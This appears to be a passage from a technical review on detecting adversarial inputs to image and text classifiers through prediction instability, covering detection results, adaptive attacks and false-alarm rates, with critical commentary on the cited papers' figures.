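A larger comparison in the same paper, described as "illustrative of observed trends", is less reliable. For the original prompts on ambiguous MMLU questions, the paper reports an average logit margin of 1.5 and an average effective vocabulary size of 1.01. An average margin of 1.5 requires an average effective vocabulary size of at least about 1.4, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Even if the figures are accepted, the original prompts had a higher average bound on the ambiguous questions (1,983) than on questions the model answered confidently and well (772), although accuracy fell much further on the ambiguous ones under the changes.

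A more direct test would calculate the tie distance, the logit margin and the Token Constraint Bound from each original prompt, then run the same set of checked rewordings for every question and record which answers change. Comparing the scores' AUROCs for predicting those changes would show whether the hidden state improves prediction beyond the margin alone. The questions need more than two possible answers, because with only two the tie distance and the margin will have the same AUROC. Recording the hidden state for each rewording would also show whether a score's wrong prediction occurred because the hidden state moved unusually far or because it moved directly toward a rival answer.

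## Using instability to detect attacked inputs

An unstable answer can be a sign that someone has already altered the input. Attacked images often get high confidence in a wrong class, so confidence alone doesn't reveal the attack. But the wrong answer may depend on a precise pattern of small pixel changes, and blurring or compressing the image can damage that pattern enough to change the answer again. Detectors that check for this change work fairly well against attackers who don't know about them, but there is much weaker evidence that they work against attackers who do.

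### Why a confident answer can be unstable

Suppose a two-class network has a correct-answer margin of 2.0 on a clean image, and an attack lowers it by 7.0, to −5.0. The network now gives the wrong class a confidence of 0.993. If blurring removes 80% of the attack's effect and changes little else, the margin rises by 5.6 to 0.6, and the label flips back. A clean image with a confidence of 0.993 has no adversarial change to remove, so blurring usually won't change its label. As with the noisy images discussed earlier, the label's stability provides information that the logits don't.

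Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain the instability with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. If *f* is the confidence in one class and *r* a small further change to the image, then

$$f(x + r) \approx f(x) + r \cdot \nabla f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} \nabla^2 f(x)\, r$$

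For a change of L2 length δ, the last two terms add up to at most $\delta M_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 M_2$. Here $M_1$ is the norm of the gradient, and $M_2$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. (A limit on how far confidence can fall requires the most negative eigenvalue instead.)

If δ is 0.5, $M_1$ is 0.1 and $M_2$ is 0.2, the confidence can change by at most 0.075. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are ten times as large, the limit is 0.75. Dziedzic and Krishnan report that attacked images close to the originals show higher sensitivity in both terms.

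This explanation works best for attacks that stop just past the decision boundary. At a confidence of 0.993, saturation makes the confidence's gradient less than 1% of the margin's. The prediction would then look very stable under the expansion, even if blurring flips it. When blurring flips a confident wrong answer, a better explanation is that it damages the attacker's pattern.

Dziedzic and Krishnan tested how often a mild change to an attacked image restores the right answer. They made the attacked images by searching for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify each one, which reduced its accuracy to 0%. Adding noise to these images or compressing them brought accuracy back to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% on clean images. The size of the change made by the noise or compression mattered more than its type. But an attacker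 could defeat all of these defences with a larger change to the original image, which Dziedzic and Krishnan report was still imperceptible.

### Detecting attacks that ignore the detector

Kalita and Singh tested detection on 14 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks. They attacked 500 images per run with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and did not try to evade detection. The table shows the AUROC for separating clean from attacked images, with clean images as the positive cases.

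| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency score, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of the embedding | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The consistency score, which combines label stability with changes in confidence, beat plain confidence in all 42 runs at every budget. Kalita and Singh had predicted this before running the experiment. Movement of the embedding (the internal vector that feeds the last layer) under the same six mild changes was the best detector at all three budgets. The embedding can move a long way without the label flipping, which may be why this score remained effective at 8/255. The consistency score became less effective, probably because a larger budget lets the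 attack put the wrong class further ahead.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's embedding is from those of the training images, allowing for their usual spread, rather than how stable the image is. It detected attacked images better as the attacks grew larger.

Adding random noise alone detected almost no attacked inputs at the larger perturbation budgets. The noise doesn't remove the attacker's pattern, and its own effects mostly cancel out, as in the earlier linear example. Dziedzic and Krishnan had more success with noise, but they tuned its strength and used attacks that stayed close to the original image.

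The AUROC of 0.023 for confidence at 8/255 means that attacked images almost always had higher confidence than clean ones. A detector that flags *high* confidence would therefore have an AUROC of 0.977, better than any score in the table. Its AUROC would be 0.895 at 4/255 and only 0.630 at 2/255. Such a detector would be unreliable in practice, because an attacker could evade it by stopping at a moderate confidence. Its success here still shows how easy an attack is to detect when the attacker doesn't try to hide it.

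A low consistency score also doesn't prove that anyone attacked the image. Photographs of house numbers fit none of the network's classes, and the score separated them from ordinary CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.841, slightly higher than for any of the attacks.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Kalita and Singh then gave the attacker knowledge of the consistency score. Their adaptive attack tries to maximise

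$$\text{CE}(x', y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\Bigl[\text{CE}(x'_k, \hat y) + \lvert c_k - c \rvert\Bigr]$$

where CE(*x*, *j*) is the cross-entropy of image *x* for class *j*, *y* is the correct class, and $x'_k$ is the attacked image *x′* after mild change *k*. The network currently predicts class $\hat y$ for *x′*, and *c* and $c_k$ are its top confidences for *x′* and $x'_k$. The first term rewards a wrong answer. The second penalises instability, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

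JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so the attack handles it with the remedy described earlier for rounded pixels. The search took 20 steps on four of the networks:

| Budget | Penalty λ | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
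| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

Kalita and Singh conclude that, with this objective, an attacker can fool the network or keep the input stable but can rarely do both. The results with the strong penalty seem to support this, because the attacks evade the detector but almost never change the prediction. The moderate penalty seems to be a counterexample, because 70% of the attacks succeed and the detector's performance is not far above chance.

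However, the AUROC appears to cover all attacked images, including those where the attack failed. If so, 0.67 is a weighted average of the detector's AUROC on the 70% of images where the attack succeeded and its AUROC on the 30% where it failed. The AUROC for successful attacks could be from 0.53 to 0.96. If the failed attempts were as stable as the images in the strong-penalty row, where nearly every attack failed, the AUROC for successful attacks would be about 0.92.

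Another result suggests that the true figure is in the upper part of that range. Among the images attacked with the moderate penalty at 4/255, the consistency score separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.87, so the wrong predictions were usually less stable. This supports Kalita and Singh's conclusion for the attack they ran.

But the attack's objective may have created much of the conflict between the two goals. At the start of the search, the network usually still predicts the correct class, so $\hat y$ equals *y*. The first term lowers the probability of *y* on the image, while the penalty raises it on the six altered copies. Those copies closely resemble the image, and if they were identical to it, the objective would be (1 − λ) times the cross-entropy for the correct class. With λ = 5, maximising this would make the network more confident in the correct class.

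The two terms favour the same class only after the prediction has become wrong. The success rate may therefore be only 6% because the search rarely got started, rather than because stable wrong answers are scarce.

A better attack would choose a wrong class in advance and make it as likely as possible on the image and all six copies, so that changing the prediction and evading detection don't conflict from the first step. It should try several wrong classes, use more steps and restarts, and adjust the penalty for each image. The tester should then report the share of images on which the attack both changes the prediction and evades detection at a fixed threshold. Kalita and Singh don't report this share, though they acknowledge that a stronger attack might do both. They also didn't run an adaptive attack against the embedding score, their best detector.

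A stronger attack would probably do better. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and that testers have to tune them to each defence. One objective with three penalty weights is therefore a useful first test, but its failure is only weak evidence that a determined attacker would also fail.

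The attacker may not need to know which mild changes the detector uses. Dziedzic and Krishnan built attacked images on the assumption that the defender adds a particular kind of random noise, then tested them against defences that used six kinds of noise or compression. Accuracy fell from 91–93% without an attack to between 3% and 47%, although the attacker had made only one adaptive step. With unlimited steps, the attack could reduce accuracy to 0%. These defences were meant to restore the right label rather than detect attacks, but a detector that relies on label flips has the same weakness, because it misses any attacked image whose wrong label survives noise and compression.

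### Attacks on confidence alone

Calibration attacks change a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label. Obadinma and colleagues tested whether three standard detectors could detect these attacks. The first estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which an image's neighbours spread out inside the network. The second uses the Mahalanobis distance, and the third, SpectralDefense, checks for unusual frequency patterns. The table gives their AUROCs for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

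| Attack | Local dimensionality | Mahalanobis distance | SpectralDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, ordinary | 0.901 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Square Attack, underconfidence | 0.542 | 0.902 | 0.705 |
| Square Attack, overconfidence | 0.639 | 0.781 | 0.523 |
| Square Attack, maximum miscalibration | 0.545 | 0.894 | 0.716 |
| PGD, ordinary | 0.937 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| PGD, underconfidence | 0.645 | 0.831 | 0.749 |
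| PGD, overconfidence | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.942 |
| PGD, maximum miscalibration | 0.633 | 0.819 | 0.648 |

SpectralDefense detected ordinary Square Attack images perfectly but performed close to chance on overconfidence attacks made with the same search. This may be partly because many of those attacks barely changed the image, since the median one needed only a single query. Such attacks are hard to detect, but they also do little harm. The underconfidence results are more worrying because those attacks halved the average confidence.

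The detectors didn't get worse in every case, although Obadinma and colleagues describe the decreases as consistent. On Caltech-101, the local-dimensionality detector did slightly better on PGD overconfidence attacks than on ordinary PGD (0.891 against 0.848). On traffic signs, SpectralDefense stayed at 0.948 or above on all the PGD attacks.

None of these detectors checks stability under mild changes. A stability score would probably detect many underconfidence attacks, because they move images close to a tie, where a small change can flip the label. It would also flag naturally ambiguous images. Overconfidence attacks widen the logit margin, so they may make an image look more stable.

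### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity for text

A detector for text can mask words instead of blurring pixels. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, describe such a method for text classifiers:

1. Convert the text to one vector by averaging the final-layer vectors of its tokens.
2. Rank the words by importance, using the size of the gradient of the loss for the predicted class with respect to each word's embedding.
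3. Replace one of the 20 most important words with a mask token, recalculate the text's vector, and record the cosine distance between the new vector and the original. Restore the word and repeat for the other 19.
4. Give the distances and importance scores, in the order of the words, to a small neural network trained to distinguish clean from attacked texts.

Masking a word moved the vector by an average of 0.014 in clean texts and 0.028 in attacked ones. Tuck and Verma attribute this to the unusual sensitivity of the words the attacker changed. But masking randomly chosen words gave almost the same contrast, 0.013 against 0.026, which suggests the whole text had become less stable. Choosing important words still helped the trained detector, perhaps because it also receives their importance scores and positions.

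Tuck and Verma tested the method on film reviews, business reviews and news topics with two classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace whole words, while DeepWordBug edits characters. Averaging their results for each attack gives these accuracies:

| Attack | GPS, important words | GPS, random words | TextShield | Sharpness detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83% | 71% | 81% | 85% |
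| TextFooler | 89% | 78% | 86% | 87% |
| DeepWordBug | 93% | 83% | 85% | 85% |

TextShield combines several importance measures, and the sharpness detector measures how quickly the loss can rise near the input. GPS had the highest overall average, 88.5%, but the sharpness detector did better against BERT-Attack. Tuck and Verma's claim of more than 85% accuracy is true on average, but accuracy was below 85% for 5 of the 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack.

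The method often worked on datasets and attacks that were not used in its training. The one large exception was when it was trained on DeepWordBug and tested on BERT-Attack. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.649 in that test, compared with 0.943 on DeepWordBug.

Tuck and Verma included only attacks that had fooled the classifier, so the detector never had to distinguish a successful attack from a harmless edit. It may partly have learned to recognise edited text. Testing it on edits that leave the prediction unchanged would show whether it has. If so, it would raise false alarms for people who make typos or choose unusual words.

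The reported GPS experiments also include no adaptive attack. Such an attack would be easy to design because word-substitution attacks already try many candidates. The attacker could keep the answer-changing substitution with the lowest detector score. The results therefore apply to attackers who don't know about GPS. They also come from two fairly small text classifiers, not current chat models.

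### False alarms when attacks are rare

The test set for GPS contained equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, but real attacks may be much rarer. If a share π of inputs are attacked, and the detector flags a share *t* of attacked inputs and a share *f* of clean ones, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}$$

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), an extended version of the paper, reports results for a variant that ranks words more slowly. In news-topic classification, the variant caught 92% of texts attacked with TextFooler, and 77% of the texts it flagged had been attacked. With equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, these figures mean it flagged about 27% of the clean ones.

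If one text in 1,000 is attacked, 100,000 texts will include 100 attacks. The detector catches 92 of them but also flags about 27,200 clean texts, so only about one flag in 300 is correct. If one text in 100 is attacked, about one flag in 30 is correct.

For the image detectors, Kalita and Singh report AUROCs without detection rates at fixed thresholds, so the same calculation needs an assumption. If the embedding scores of clean and attacked images follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.936 gives these results for 100,000 images with 100 attacks:

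| Clean images flagged | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 | 999 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 17 | 100 | 15% |

At this attack rate, a detector that catches 92% of attacks must flag fewer than one clean input in 1,000 for even half of its flags to be correct. Whether a lower share of correct flags is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged inputs. Running a slower check on 1,000 images may take very little effort, but having a radiologist review them would take a lot. An attacker who knows about the detector would also reduce the number of attacks it catches, without reducing the number of false alarms.
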